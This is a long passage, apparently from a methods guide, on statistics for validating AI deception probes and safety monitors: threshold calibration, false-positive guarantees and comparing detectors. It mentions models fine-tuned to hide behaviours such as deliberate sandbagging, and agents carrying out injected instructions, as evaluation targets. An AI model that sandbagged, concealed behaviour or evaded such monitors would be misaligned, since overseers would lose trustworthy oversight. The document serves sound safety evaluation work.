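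Readers should check when the researchers fixed the threshold. Arredondo Montero observes that reviewers of diagnostic studies often assume a threshold was set in advance just because the study reports one.

AUROC needs no calibration split either, because it depends only on how the detector ranks positives against negatives. *PIVKA-II and hematological parameters*, a 2026 study of blood tests for liver cancer, illustrates how much more stable AUROC is than a threshold.

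In the PIVKA-II study, correcting for overfitting changed the AUROC of the main blood marker only from 0.754 to 0.753. But when the researchers chose a new cutoff in each of 1,000 bootstrap resamples, the middle 95% of the cutoffs ranged from 59 to 716 units. An AUROC must still come from transcripts that were not used to train the detector.

*Beyond Modified Transudates* reports a similar result for a test of cats' abdominal fluid for a viral disease. A threshold of 7.54, fixed in advance, had a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 88.1%. Choosing the threshold by the Youden index would have given 6.3, with the same error rates on the same data. Across 3,000 resamples, the Youden threshold ranged from 3.6 to 17.4, while the AUROC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99.

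Another exception applies only to the FNR, when researchers set the threshold using only the scores of honest transcripts, for instance so that the detector flags 1% of them. The deceptive transcripts don't influence that choice, so all of them can serve as test data, and the binomial interval for the FNR at that threshold is valid. Researchers can't use the same honest transcripts to show that the FPR is 1%, because they chose the threshold to produce that figure.

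### Alternatives when positives are scarce

Splitting the data greatly reduces precision when positives are few. If researchers with 50 deceptive transcripts use 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, even a perfect result of no misses in 25 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the FNR of 11.3%, compared with 5.8% for no misses in 50. The threshold is also chosen using only 25 positives. Several methods use every transcript for both calibration and testing while limiting the bias.

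One option is nested cross-validation. The researchers divide the data into, say, five parts and set one aside. They use the other four to train the detector and choose the threshold, with an inner round of cross-validation so that the threshold comes from scores on transcripts the detector was not trained on. They test the detector and threshold on the part they set aside, and repeat until each part has served as test data once. No transcript influences the threshold applied to it. But the pooled error rates combine results from five slightly different detectors with five thresholds, and the training sets overlap, so a binomial interval is only approximate.

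Leeflang and colleagues tested the extreme version, which leaves out one person at a time. Across their scenarios with 40 people, estimated sensitivity ranged from 2 points too low to 4 points too high, while estimated specificity was 1 to 5 points too low. They could not explain why the method was sometimes too pessimistic.

The toy example suggests a reason. If the researchers leave out the honest score of 6.2, the gap widens and its midpoint moves down to 5.7, so 6.2 becomes a false alarm. If they leave out the deceptive score of 6.6, the midpoint moves up to about 7.1, and 6.6 becomes a miss. Leave-one-out therefore gives an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 40%, above the true rates of 14% and 36%.

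Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, compared such methods on British pregnancy and screening records. Sample splitting, leave-one-out and a single round of cross-validation gave AUROC estimates that were biased or had larger errors than the alternatives. Repeated cross-validation and the bootstrap gave unbiased estimates. The comparison covered the AUROC of fitted models, so it doesn't show which method best estimates error rates at a chosen threshold.

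The bootstrap method estimates the bias, called optimism, and removes it:

1. Draw a bootstrap resample from the data.
2. Repeat every step that used the labels, including the choice of threshold, on the resample.
3. Measure the FNR at the new threshold, both in the resample and in the original data.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and average the difference between the two rates.

corrected FNR = apparent FNR + average (FNR in original data − FNR in resample)

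*Selection of optimal quantile protein biomarkers based on cell-level immunohistochemistry data* describes a version of this procedure for cutoffs that uses 200 to 500 resamples. *Diagnostic prediction of ulcerative colitis using simplified endoscopic features* included 103 patients with the disease and 352 without it. In that study, the correction lowered sensitivity from 75.7% to 73.4% and specificity from 64.8% to 64.0%.

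Researchers often leave out the second step. *Predicting red breast syndrome after ADM-assisted breast reconstruction* reports a bootstrap with 2,000 resamples and an estimated optimism of almost zero. But the researchers chose their cutoffs once, on the full data, instead of choosing them again in each resample, so, as the paper acknowledges, the estimate doesn't fully account for the optimism from choosing the cutoffs.

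Corrected estimates also lack a reliable confidence interval. *Bootstrap Confidence Limits for Bootstrap Overfitting-Corrected Model Performance* (2025) tested several intervals on 5,000 simulated data sets, each with 200 cases and 15 predictors, of which only one was informative. A simple method shifts the ordinary bootstrap interval by the estimated optimism. Its nominal 95% intervals for a rescaled version of AUROC contained the true value only 65% of the time. The method that did best across three performance measures reached 85% for the rescaled AUROC.

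Resampling is therefore useful for researchers who are developing a detector and want a fair estimate from few transcripts. To claim that the FNR is below a given level, they need a valid upper bound. They can get one by freezing the threshold and testing it on a separate split, though the bound may be wide.

### Calibrating on benign examples alone

Detection researchers can instead set the threshold on a separate collection of ordinary, harmless text, which is plentiful. This uses no positives, so every deceptive transcript remains available for the test.

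The best-known case is a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained linear probes to detect deception. Cooney and colleagues replicated the study, which they say reported a TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%. They found a discrepancy in the released code that calibrated the threshold, and when they corrected it, the TPR fell to 73.2%. The FNR therefore rose from about 4% to 27%, a far larger change than the bias in any of the medical simulations. Cooney and colleagues list fragile threshold calibration among the recurring problems that can substantially change the headline results of lie-detection research.

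A separate calibration set prevents one kind of error but not others. Researchers must also compute scores the same way for calibration and testing. Cooney and colleagues score a message by averaging the scores of the tokens (word fragments) in the model's answer, excluding its reasoning. A threshold based on single-token scores would not give the intended false-alarm rate for these averages.

The benign set must also resemble the honest transcripts that the detector will score. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold of their version of the probe so that it flagged 1% of Alpaca responses. They then tested it on models they had fine-tuned to conceal a behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly at maths. The median AUROC was 0.75, so the probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not. But at that threshold its median balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and specificity,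 was 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Balanced accuracy alone doesn't show whether a low score comes from misses or false alarms. Strict thresholds often miss many positives, and honest answers to pointed questions about a model's hidden behaviour may score quite differently from answers to everyday requests. Researchers who set a threshold for a 1% FPR on a benign set should therefore measure the FPR again on honest transcripts from the test setting and report it with the FNR.

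## How many negatives a promised false-positive rate requires

Suppose researchers want to promise that their probe flags at most 5% of honest transcripts. They have 100 honest transcripts for calibration, separate from the training and test data, and they set the threshold so that the probe flags exactly 5 of them. In 62% of such experiments, the true false-positive rate at that threshold is above 5%. To make the promise with 95% confidence, they need a threshold that flags only 1 of the 100. To promise a rate of at most 1% with the same confidence, 100 transcripts are too few, even if the threshold flags none of them.

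### Ranking the calibration scores

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the FPR budget α and the acceptable risk δ of exceeding it, for example 5% each.
2. Score the m calibration negatives and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Take the r-th largest score as the threshold. The rank r depends only on m, α and δ, so the researchers can work it out before they see any scores.
4. Raise an alarm only when a new score is strictly above the threshold.

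To find r, consider the 5% of all honest transcripts that would score highest. The true FPR exceeds 5% exactly when the threshold is so low that all of these transcripts, and some others, score above it. This happens when fewer than r of the calibration transcripts come from that top 5%. Each calibration transcript has a 5% chance of coming from it, so the count is binomial. In general,

P(true FPR > α) = P(fewer than r of m in the top α) = Σ C(m, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(m − k), for k from 0 to r − 1

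The researchers use the largest r for which this probability is at most δ. Equivalently, the true FPR at the r-th largest score follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution. Its average is r/(m + 1), and its 95th percentile is the 95% upper bound on the FPR. This holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution.

The bound is also the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for r − 1 false alarms in m negatives, so ordinary software can compute it. It remains valid even though the threshold comes from these same transcripts, because the researchers fixed the rank in advance. The table shows the results for 100 calibration negatives.

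| Threshold | Calibration transcripts flagged | Average true FPR | 95% upper bound | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 2nd highest | 1 | 2.0% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| 3rd highest | 2 | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| 4th highest | 3 | 4.0% | 7.6% | 25.8% |
| 5th highest | 4 | 5.0% | 8.9% | 43.6% |
| 6th highest | 5 | 5.9% | 10.2% | 61.6% |

The second-highest score is the lowest threshold that supports a 5% promise, and the fifth-highest is the lowest that supports a 10% promise. Both thresholds make the detector stricter than the promised rates allow. At the second-highest score, the true FPR averages only 2%, so the probe misses deceptive transcripts that a threshold with a true FPR closer to 5% would catch. With 1,000 calibration negatives, the researchers could use the 39th-highest score for the 5% promise, and the true FPR would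 average 3.9%.

A score must be strictly above the threshold to raise an alarm, because scores can tie. If a language-model monitor rates transcripts from 0 to 10, the second-highest rating among honest transcripts might be 7, and a dozen others might share it. Raising an alarm at 7 or more would flag all of them. With alarms only above 7, ties can make the true FPR lower than the formula implies, but never higher.

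### The minimum number of negatives

The strictest threshold available is the highest calibration score, where r = 1. The true FPR there exceeds α only if none of the m negatives comes from the top α, which has probability (1 − α)^m. The procedure therefore works only if

(1 − α)^m ≤ δ, so m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, promising a false-positive rate of at most 5% requires 59 negatives, and promising at most 1% requires 299. The calculation is the same for false-negative rates, so a detector with no misses needs the same numbers of positives to support those limits. With fewer negatives, no threshold supports the promise, and the researchers have to collect more data, promise a higher rate or lower the confidence.

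The rule comes from Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits one kind of error and then minimises the other. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) showed how to apply it to any classifier that produces a score. The algorithm randomly splits the negatives in half, trains the classifier on one half and all the positives, and uses the other half to set the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that only the half used for the threshold has a minimum size. More training data can help the classifier find positives, but it doesn't make the promised FPR more likely to hold.

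Tong and colleagues also simulated the usual practice of choosing the lowest threshold with an observed FPR of at most 5%. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 scores each, with about half of the scores from negatives. The true FPR was above 5% in about half of the data sets. Estimating the FPR by five-fold cross-validation instead made no difference. Larger samples would bring the true FPR closer to 5%, but it would still be above 5% about half of the time, because the method leaves no margin below the limit.

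Their paper swaps two of its example minimum sample sizes. The correct minimums are 29 negatives for a 10% false-positive budget at 95% confidence, and 45 for a 5% budget at 90% confidence.

### Conformal thresholds hold on average

Split conformal prediction uses the same ranked scores to support a weaker promise. If a new honest transcript comes from the same source as the m calibration transcripts, its score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands above the r-th largest calibration score is therefore at most r/(m + 1). To keep this chance within the budget, the researchers use

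r = α(m + 1), rounded down

With 100 negatives and a maximum false-positive rate of 5%, r is 5. The chance that the detector flags the next honest transcript is then 5/101, or just under 5%.

This chance is an average over all possible calibration sets, but the researchers have only one and keep using its threshold. In the table for 100 negatives, the true FPR at the fifth-highest score exceeds 5% in 44% of calibration sets, and its 95% upper bound is 8.9%. The conformal threshold for a 5% budget is the same score that the high-confidence rule picks for a 10% budget.

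The weaker promise needs about a third as many negatives:

| FPR budget | Negatives needed for 95% confidence | Negatives needed for a conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

A guarantee that holds on average may be enough for an organisation that recalibrates often or runs many detectors, because thresholds that are too low and too high partly offset each other. A safety claim about a single detector with a fixed threshold should use the high-confidence guarantee. A report that calls a threshold "conformal" or "calibrated to 5%" should state whether the guarantee holds on average or with high confidence.

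### Learn then Test

Another way to get a high-confidence promise is to treat the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests, an approach Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues call Learn then Test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) describes a version that starts at the strictest threshold and works down. For an FPR budget of α, researchers test at each threshold whether the true FPR could be as high as α. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few false alarms if the true FPR were α. The researchers move to the next lower threshold as long as the p-value is at most δ, and stop the first time it exceeds δ. Because the order is fixed, they don't need to correct for the number of tests.

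With 100 negatives and a 5% limit on the false-positive rate, the p-value is 3.7% after one false alarm and 11.8% after two. The search therefore ends at almost the same threshold as the ranking rule. Learn then Test is more useful for error rates that don't always rise as the threshold falls, such as the share of wrong answers among those a system accepts.

Brom studied that case with models that choose an answer from a list of options and report a confidence. Software acts on an answer if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. The promise was that at least 95%, 99% or 99.5% of the answers the software acted on would be correct. Brom randomly split 2,000 requests to a digital assistant in half, set the threshold on one half, checked the promise on the other, and repeated this 1,000 times.

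Brom tried ten combinations of model and language with three accuracy targets each. One method picked the lowest threshold at which the observed accuracy, a point estimate, met the target. In three of the 30 cases, the target was so easy that this method never missed it. In the other 27, it missed the target in 28% to 64% of splits. Learn then Test missed the target in at most 11% of splits.

Some of these misses come from chance in the second half, because a sound threshold can fall short on 1,000 requests. Brom therefore ran a second comparison that treated all 2,000 requests as the population. The point estimate missed the promised accuracy in 39% to 53% of calibration samples wherever the target was demanding, while Learn then Test missed it in at most 3.2%. Learn then Test's formal guarantee was only approximate, because the candidate thresholds came from the calibration data instead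 of a list fixed in advance, but it held up well. These percentages don't carry over to an FPR, because they concern accuracy among accepted answers. The point estimate's miss rate does agree with simulations by Tong and colleagues, where a threshold with no safety margin failed about half the time.

Learn then Test is safer than the point estimate but accepts fewer answers. For one commercial model on Portuguese requests with a 99% target, the software could act on 859 of every 1,000 requests using the point estimate, but only 251 using Learn then Test. With the same target and 250 calibration requests, Learn then Test found no valid threshold for any model. The point estimate still produced one, but it missed the target in 50% to 65% of the splits.

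### Setting the threshold from positives

Researchers who care most about misses can reverse the procedure. They set the threshold at the r-th lowest score among the calibration positives and raise an alarm at that score or above. The same formulas then give the limit on the FNR, and the FPR is whatever the detector has at that threshold.

With 50 deceptive transcripts, a threshold at the second-lowest score supports a promised FNR of 10%, because the 95% upper bound is 9.1%. No threshold supports a promise of 5%, which requires at least 59 deceptive transcripts. A conformal threshold for a 5% target is also the second-lowest score, but the true FNR there exceeds 5% in 28% of calibration sets.

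Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested the conformal version on two public image detectors. At the same threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Sandireddy then randomly split 4,306 images in half 200 times and set thresholds from the positives in one half. With a 5% target, the average miss rate in the other half was 4.8% to 4.9%. The miss rate varied by about one percentage point between splits, so individual splits could exceed the target.

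A low overall miss rate can hide a weak category. With the 5% target, both detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, but lower miss rates on easier images offset this in the overall rate. Tightening the target from 5% to 1% raised the FPR from 1.2–3.0% to 6.7–21.9%, depending on the detector and the scoring rule. Some positives had a score of zero, and a threshold low enough to catch nearly all positives also flagged many harmless images.

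The high-confidence version suits rare events with serious consequences. Tong and colleagues applied it to forecasts of state-led mass killings, with 60 events among 6,365 observations, and used half of the events to set the threshold. They concluded that limiting the share of missed events to 20%, with 90% confidence, was reasonable if users could accept false alarms in up to 40% of cases without a mass killing.

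### TPR at a fixed FPR

Papers on detectors often report the TPR at an FPR of 1%, usually with a threshold set from the negatives in the test set. With fewer than 100 negatives, a single false alarm puts the FPR above 1%, so the threshold must be at or above the highest negative score. The reported figure is then the TPR with no observed false alarms, and its threshold depends on a single honest transcript, the one with the highest score. Interpolating between points on the ROC curve gives a number for exactly 1% but adds no information about that part of the curve.

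AI Liar has 27 honest transcripts. With the threshold set at their highest score, the true FPR averages 3.6%, with a 95% upper bound of 10.5%. The true FPR could therefore be ten times the one stated alongside a TPR measured at that threshold. Bajwa and Poesio were right to report no figure for such sets.

With exactly 100 negatives, the label "1% FPR" is technically correct, since one false alarm is 1%. The threshold is then the second-highest score among the negatives, and the true FPR at that threshold exceeds 1% in 74% of samples. It lies between 0.4% and 4.7% in 90% of samples.

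This uncertainty about the FPR makes the TPR uncertain too. Suppose the hypothetical probe has an AUROC of 0.98 and its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups. Its TPR at a true FPR of 1% is then 72%. If the second-highest of 100 honest scores sets the threshold, the TPR lies between 58% and 89% in nine samples out of ten. This range comes only from which honest transcripts were sampled, so adding deceptive ones would not narrow it. With 1,000 honest transcripts and ten false alarms, the range is 66% to 78%.

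A standard large-sample approximation separates the two sources of error. With n positives and m negatives, the variance of the TPR at a given FPR is

TPR(1 − TPR)/n + s² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m

Here s is the slope of the ROC curve at that point. In the example the slope is nearly 13, so one percentage point of FPR changes the TPR by about 13 points. With 50 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts, the first term gives a standard error of 6 percentage points, and both terms together give 14 points. The curve is steepest at low FPRs, so small errors in the threshold matter most there.

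A binomial interval for the TPR accounts for only the first term, so it is valid at the threshold the researchers used but not at a true FPR of 1%. A more accurate report would say: "TPR 72% at a threshold whose FPR is below 4.7% with 95% confidence." Tong and colleagues proposed a version of the ROC curve based on this principle. Its horizontal axis shows a high-confidence upper bound on the FPR instead of the observed FPR, and it gives a range for the TPR at each point.

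### An audit of activation monitors

Gao applied the ranking rule to activation probes in four settings, with budgets of 5% and 10% and 95% confidence. The probes predicted:

- whether a request was high-stakes, using data from a project called Models Under Pressure;
- whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, using a published data set called LASR;
- whether an AI agent would carry out an injected instruction in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tool-using tasks;
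- whether a browser agent would fail its task in ST-WebAgentBench, which uses customer-management software.

Gao fixed each threshold before using the test data and counted independent cases instead of rows. The table gives the results for the main activation probe in each setting.

| Setting | Calibration negatives | AUROC | FPR budget | Rank used as threshold | 95% upper bound | FPR on test | TPR on test |
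|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.945 | 5% | 1 | 4.2% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| | | | 10% | 3 | 8.8% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 5% | 12 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 71.9% |
| | | | 10% | 28 | 9.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 5% | 2 | 4.7% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| | | | 10% | 5 | 8.9% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | 5% or 10% | none | none | none | none |

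In ST-WebAgentBench, Gao could not set a threshold because the calibration data had only 23 independent negatives, and even the 10% budget requires 29. With 23, the lowest false-positive rate Gao could promise was 12.2%, using the highest score as the threshold. The detector therefore raised no alarms, which would give it a false-positive rate of zero, but Gao reports this as an abstention, not as a success. The shortage is easy to overlook because the test data contained 2,237 scored steps, but these came from 173 usable runs and only 28 independent negatives.

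In the first two settings, the thresholds stayed within their budgets, but the probes missed many positives despite their high AUROCs. For high-stakes requests, the small calibration set was partly responsible. With 69 negatives, the only valid threshold for a 5% budget is the highest score, where the true FPR averages 1.4%. More negatives would have allowed a lower threshold and a higher TPR. The refusal probe had 372 negatives, so its misses at the 5% budget were due more to overlap between the scores of positives and negatives. Even a threshold with no safety margin caught just under 75% of refusals.

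Gao also compared the probes with classifiers that used only the visible text, and with monitors that combined the two. For high-stakes requests, the combined monitor and the text classifier had close AUROCs, 0.957 and 0.940, but at the 5% budget the combined monitor caught 64% of the positives and the text classifier caught 38%. The 95% interval for that difference was 15 to 43 percentage points. At the 10% budget, the difference was 8 points and its interval included zero.

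AUROC and TPR can move in opposite directions. Gao retrained a refusal monitor to do well specifically at FPRs below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% FPR budget its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and its FPR on the test set fell. Gao treats this result as exploratory because the test results were already known. A similar attempt aimed at a 5% budget lowered TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%.

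The gap between ranking and detection is largest on AgentDojo. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. A second probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. At the 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, so its TPR is below 7.6% with 95% confidence. At the 10% budget, it caught 4. Some of the gap arises because the AUROC is measured on attempts and the TPR on cases, but a reader who saw only the AUROC would have expected a useful alarm.

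Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance and therefore labels the AgentDojo test too small. When Gao used one attempt per case instead of ten, only four of the ten possible versions had enough calibration negatives for a 5% threshold. Across those four, the text-based monitor's TPR ranged from 5% to 36%.

Before the tests, Gao had also set a minimum TPR of 80% at both budgets, and no monitor reached it. The four settings are case studies, so they don't show how often activation monitors fail in general.

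The main AgentDojo probe also exceeded its promised false-positive rate at the 10% budget. The upper bound from calibration was 8.9%, but the probe raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 negative test cases, or 18.7% (95% interval 10.6% to 29.3%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred in only 0.17% of experiments. Bad luck in calibration is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases. The ranking rule guarantees nothing when the two differ, however many calibration negatives there are.

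## Testing the claim that a detector works: baselines, many candidates and sample size

The claim that a detector works can mean that the detector does better than chance, does better than a simpler method, or is good enough for a particular use. Each of these claims has its own null hypothesis, which is the statement researchers must reject with their data before making the claim.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Test |
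|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | AUROC is 0.5 | Mann–Whitney test, or a permutation test |
| Better than a baseline | The probe and the baseline have the same AUROC, or the same FNR at the same FPR | Paired DeLong test for AUROC, McNemar test for the FNR |
| Good enough | AUROC is at or below a preset minimum, or the FNR is at or above a preset maximum | One-sided confidence bound, compared with the preset value |

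An interval that excludes 0.5 supports only the claim that the detector is better than chance. For example, the interval for one of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes on Roleplaying was 0.51 to 0.60. That result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the probe ranks a deceptive transcript above an honest one only 55% of the time.

Simple methods often beat chance too. The prompt-only classifiers in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* had AUROCs of up to 0.83, so an activation probe with an AUROC of 0.80 on such data may be using only information already in the prompt. A useful baseline should therefore use all the visible information that is easy to obtain, such as the text and its length. Researchers should train it on the same examples as the probe and choose it before they see any test results.

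Zapf, Brunner and Konietschke (2015), in *A Wild Bootstrap approach for the selection of biomarkers*, show how to test whether a medical marker is good enough. Researchers set a minimum AUROC when they plan the study, and the marker passes if the lower confidence limit for its AUROC is above that minimum. Researchers have not agreed on what the minimum should be. In one paper they cite, a model is acceptable if its AUROC is above 0.75, while in another, a marker is good above 0.8 and excellent above 0.9.

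The hypothetical probe's lower limit is 0.923, so it would pass a minimum of 0.9. It would fail a requirement that the FNR be below 10%, because the one-sided upper bound on its FNR is 12.1%. A limit on the FNR at a stated FPR is usually the better requirement.

### Comparing error rates on the same transcripts

Suppose the researchers also train a text classifier as a baseline and set its threshold to give the same FPR as the probe. Both detectors score the same 50 deceptive transcripts.

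| | Baseline catches | Baseline misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe catches | 41 | 7 | 48 |
| Probe misses | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 42 | 8 | 50 |

The observed FNR is 4% for the probe (Wilson interval 1.1% to 13.5%) and 16% for the baseline (8.3% to 28.5%). The overlap between the intervals doesn't show that the detectors are equally good, because separate intervals don't account for how often the two detectors agree on the same transcript.

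McNemar's test uses only the eight transcripts on which the detectors disagree. If the two FNRs were equal, each of these transcripts would be equally likely to favour either detector, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1:

exact p = 2 × P(1 or fewer heads in 8 tosses) = 2 × (1 + 8)/256 = 7.0%

The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction:

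mid-p = 18/256 − 8/256 = 3.9%

This result passes the usual 5% level under some versions of the test but not others, so researchers should choose the version in advance. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes exact tests as too conservative, large-sample versions as prone to exceed the stated error rate, and mid-p tests as in between. Arawjo found the same pattern for the exact and mid-p versions in simulated evaluations. At a nominal 5%, the exact test gave false positives in 1.0% of the simulations with no real difference and the mid-p test in 1.9%. The mid-p test detected real differences in 33% of simulations, compared with 28% for the exact test. The mid-p test's highest false-positive rate in any synthetic scenario was 7.7%.

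A p-value doesn't give the size of the difference. The Bonett–Price interval does, and it remains usable when there are few disagreements. It adds one transcript to each of the two disagreement counts and then applies the Wald formula for paired data. If b transcripts favour the probe, c favour the baseline and n is the number of positives, the interval is

(b − c)/(n + 2) ± 1.96/(n + 2) × √(b + c + 2 − (b − c)²/(n + 2))

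In the example, this interval runs from 0.04 to 23.0 percentage points, so the probe's advantage could be negligible or very large. If the two detectors had never disagreed, the plain Wald interval would have had zero width, while the Bonett–Price interval would have been plus or minus 5.3 points.

In Arawjo's synthetic data, the Bonett–Price interval contained the true difference 97.9% of the time on average and 91.7% of the time in its worst scenario. The ordinary bootstrap averaged 78.1% and fell to 1% in its worst scenario. A modified May–Johnson interval was narrower than Bonett–Price, but Arawjo rejected it because its coverage fell to 80% in one scenario.

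Medical statisticians don't all recommend the same interval. Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, review several simulation studies. One recommends the Wald interval, among others, but two found that it performs poorly in small samples. Their own example shows how easy it is to misinterpret a wide interval. They compared two skin tests for allergies in a sample where only 8 patients were sensitive to lanolin alcohol. The difference in sensitivity was 12.5 percentage points, with an interval from −10.4 to 35.4. Erdoğan and Gülhan accept the null hypothesis and conclude that the new test is not very discriminating for lanolin. But the interval includes an advantage of 35 points, so 8 patients were too few to support either conclusion.

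The researchers should run the same comparison on the 100 honest transcripts. Thresholds that gave equal FPRs on calibration data may give unequal FPRs on test data, and a detector that raises more false alarms will usually also catch more deception.

### Comparing AUROCs

The paired DeLong test extends the DeLong variance to the difference between two AUROCs. For each deceptive transcript, it computes the share of honest transcripts that score lower on the probe and subtracts the same share for the baseline. For each honest transcript, it does the same with the share of deceptive transcripts that score higher. The variance of these differences within each class, divided by the number of transcripts in the class, is that class's contribution to the variance of the AUROC difference.

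Testing both detectors on the same transcripts makes the comparison more precise because a transcript that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other. Suppose the baseline has an AUROC of 0.94 with a standard error of 0.020, the probe has an AUROC of 0.98 with a standard error of 0.014, and the correlation between the two estimates is 0.5. The standard error of the difference is then 0.018, and the 95% interval for the difference is 0.005 to 0.075. With separate sets of transcripts, the standard error would be 0.024 and the interval would include zero.

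The test is meant for comparing two finished detectors on new data. Researchers often use it in two situations that don't meet this condition, and the resulting errors go in opposite directions.

#### Adding a probe score to a baseline model

To test whether a probe adds anything to a text classifier, researchers may fit one logistic regression on the classifier's score and another on the classifier's and probe's scores together. They then compare the two regressions' AUROCs on the same data used to fit them.

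Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, simulated this procedure with 500 patients. When the added marker was useless, the DeLong test rejected the null hypothesis at most 0.6% of the time instead of 5%. It also missed useful markers. In one setting, with two uncorrelated markers of equal strength, it detected the added marker in 36% of data sets, compared with 91% for a likelihood-ratio test.

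This explains some contradictory results in medical studies. In one that Vickers and colleagues cite, body mass index significantly predicted high-grade prostate cancer in the regression (p = 0.001), but the increase in AUROC from 0.718 to 0.725 was not significant (p = 0.6).

The DeLong test fails because the two models are nested, meaning the larger one contains the smaller one. If the probe score is useless, its fitted coefficient is close to zero and both models rank the transcripts almost identically. The test assumes that the difference in AUROC is roughly normally distributed, but *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* (Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino, 2012) found that it is not in this case. *Comparing ROC curves derived from regression models* (Seshan, Gonen and Begg) showed that both the test statistic and its estimated variance are seriously biased.

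The better test is whether the probe score's coefficient in the larger model is zero. A likelihood-ratio test compares how well the two models fit, and the result is significant at the 5% level if twice the difference in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84. The probe must be trained on other data. A significant coefficient shows that the probe adds information but not how much, so researchers should also report the AUROCs of both models on new data.

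*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* defends the DeLong test by pointing out that it is valid for nested models if researchers fit both models, freeze them and then test them on independent data. Used this way, the test assesses only whether those two fitted models differ in AUROC.

#### Comparing cross-validated scores

With cross-validation, the same test finds false differences too often, because the folds share training data and their results are not independent. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, compared pairs of models with equal expected performance. The DeLong test wrongly found a difference in 21% of comparisons after one round of ten-fold cross-validation and in 77% after 30 rounds. The error rate rises because more rounds add results but no data, and a standard test counts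 each result as new evidence.

Zeng and colleagues reviewed 210 biomedical studies from high-impact journals that tested differences between cross-validated models, and 97% ignored the dependence between folds. They propose a test called SHARP, which repeatedly splits the data into independent halves to estimate this dependence. For detectors, it is simpler to freeze both detectors and compare them on a test split.

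### The best of many probes

Researchers rarely train only one probe. In a model with 32 layers, they commonly train a probe on each layer's activations and report the best one.

Suppose none of the 32 probes detects anything, and their errors are independent. On 50 positives and 100 negatives, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((50 + 100 + 1)/(12 × 50 × 100)) = 0.050

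The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 32 useless probes would have an AUROC of 0.60 on average. In about 56% of such searches, at least one probe would have a 95% interval entirely above 0.5. With 27 transcripts of each kind, as in AI Liar, the best probe would average 0.66.

The search also inflates the measured performance of good probes. If all 32 probes had a true AUROC of 0.80, the best one would score about 0.88 on the same 150 transcripts.

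Neighbouring layers in a real model contain much of the same information, so their probes' AUROCs are not independent. If all 32 probes were useless and their AUROCs had a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the highest AUROC would average only 0.53. Researchers seldom know the correlation, so they can't simply calculate the expected bias and subtract it.

The cleanest solution is to choose the layer on separate data, as Cooney and colleagues did. Only that layer is then evaluated on the test split, so its interval needs no correction for the search.

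If there isn't enough data for this, a permutation test can account for the whole search:

1. Shuffle the labels, so that no probe can have real signal.
2. Repeat every step that used the labels, including training the probes and choosing the best layer.
3. Record the AUROC of the winner.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.

The p-value is the share of all 1,001 searches (1,000 shuffled and one real) whose best candidate does at least as well as the real search's best candidate. Because every shuffle leaves the activations unchanged, the test accounts for the correlation between layers. Researchers must preserve the groups in the data when they shuffle. In AI Liar, for instance, they should swap the honest and deceptive labels within a scenario.

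Shuffling the labels for only the winning layer would not correct for the search across layers. Even repeating the whole search on shuffled labels supports only the claim that the winner is better than chance, not that it beats a baseline, because shuffling also removes any signal the baseline could use.

### Correcting for several comparisons

Researchers who report several probes need to control the family-wise error rate, which is the chance that at least one of their positive findings is false. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, this chance is 81%.

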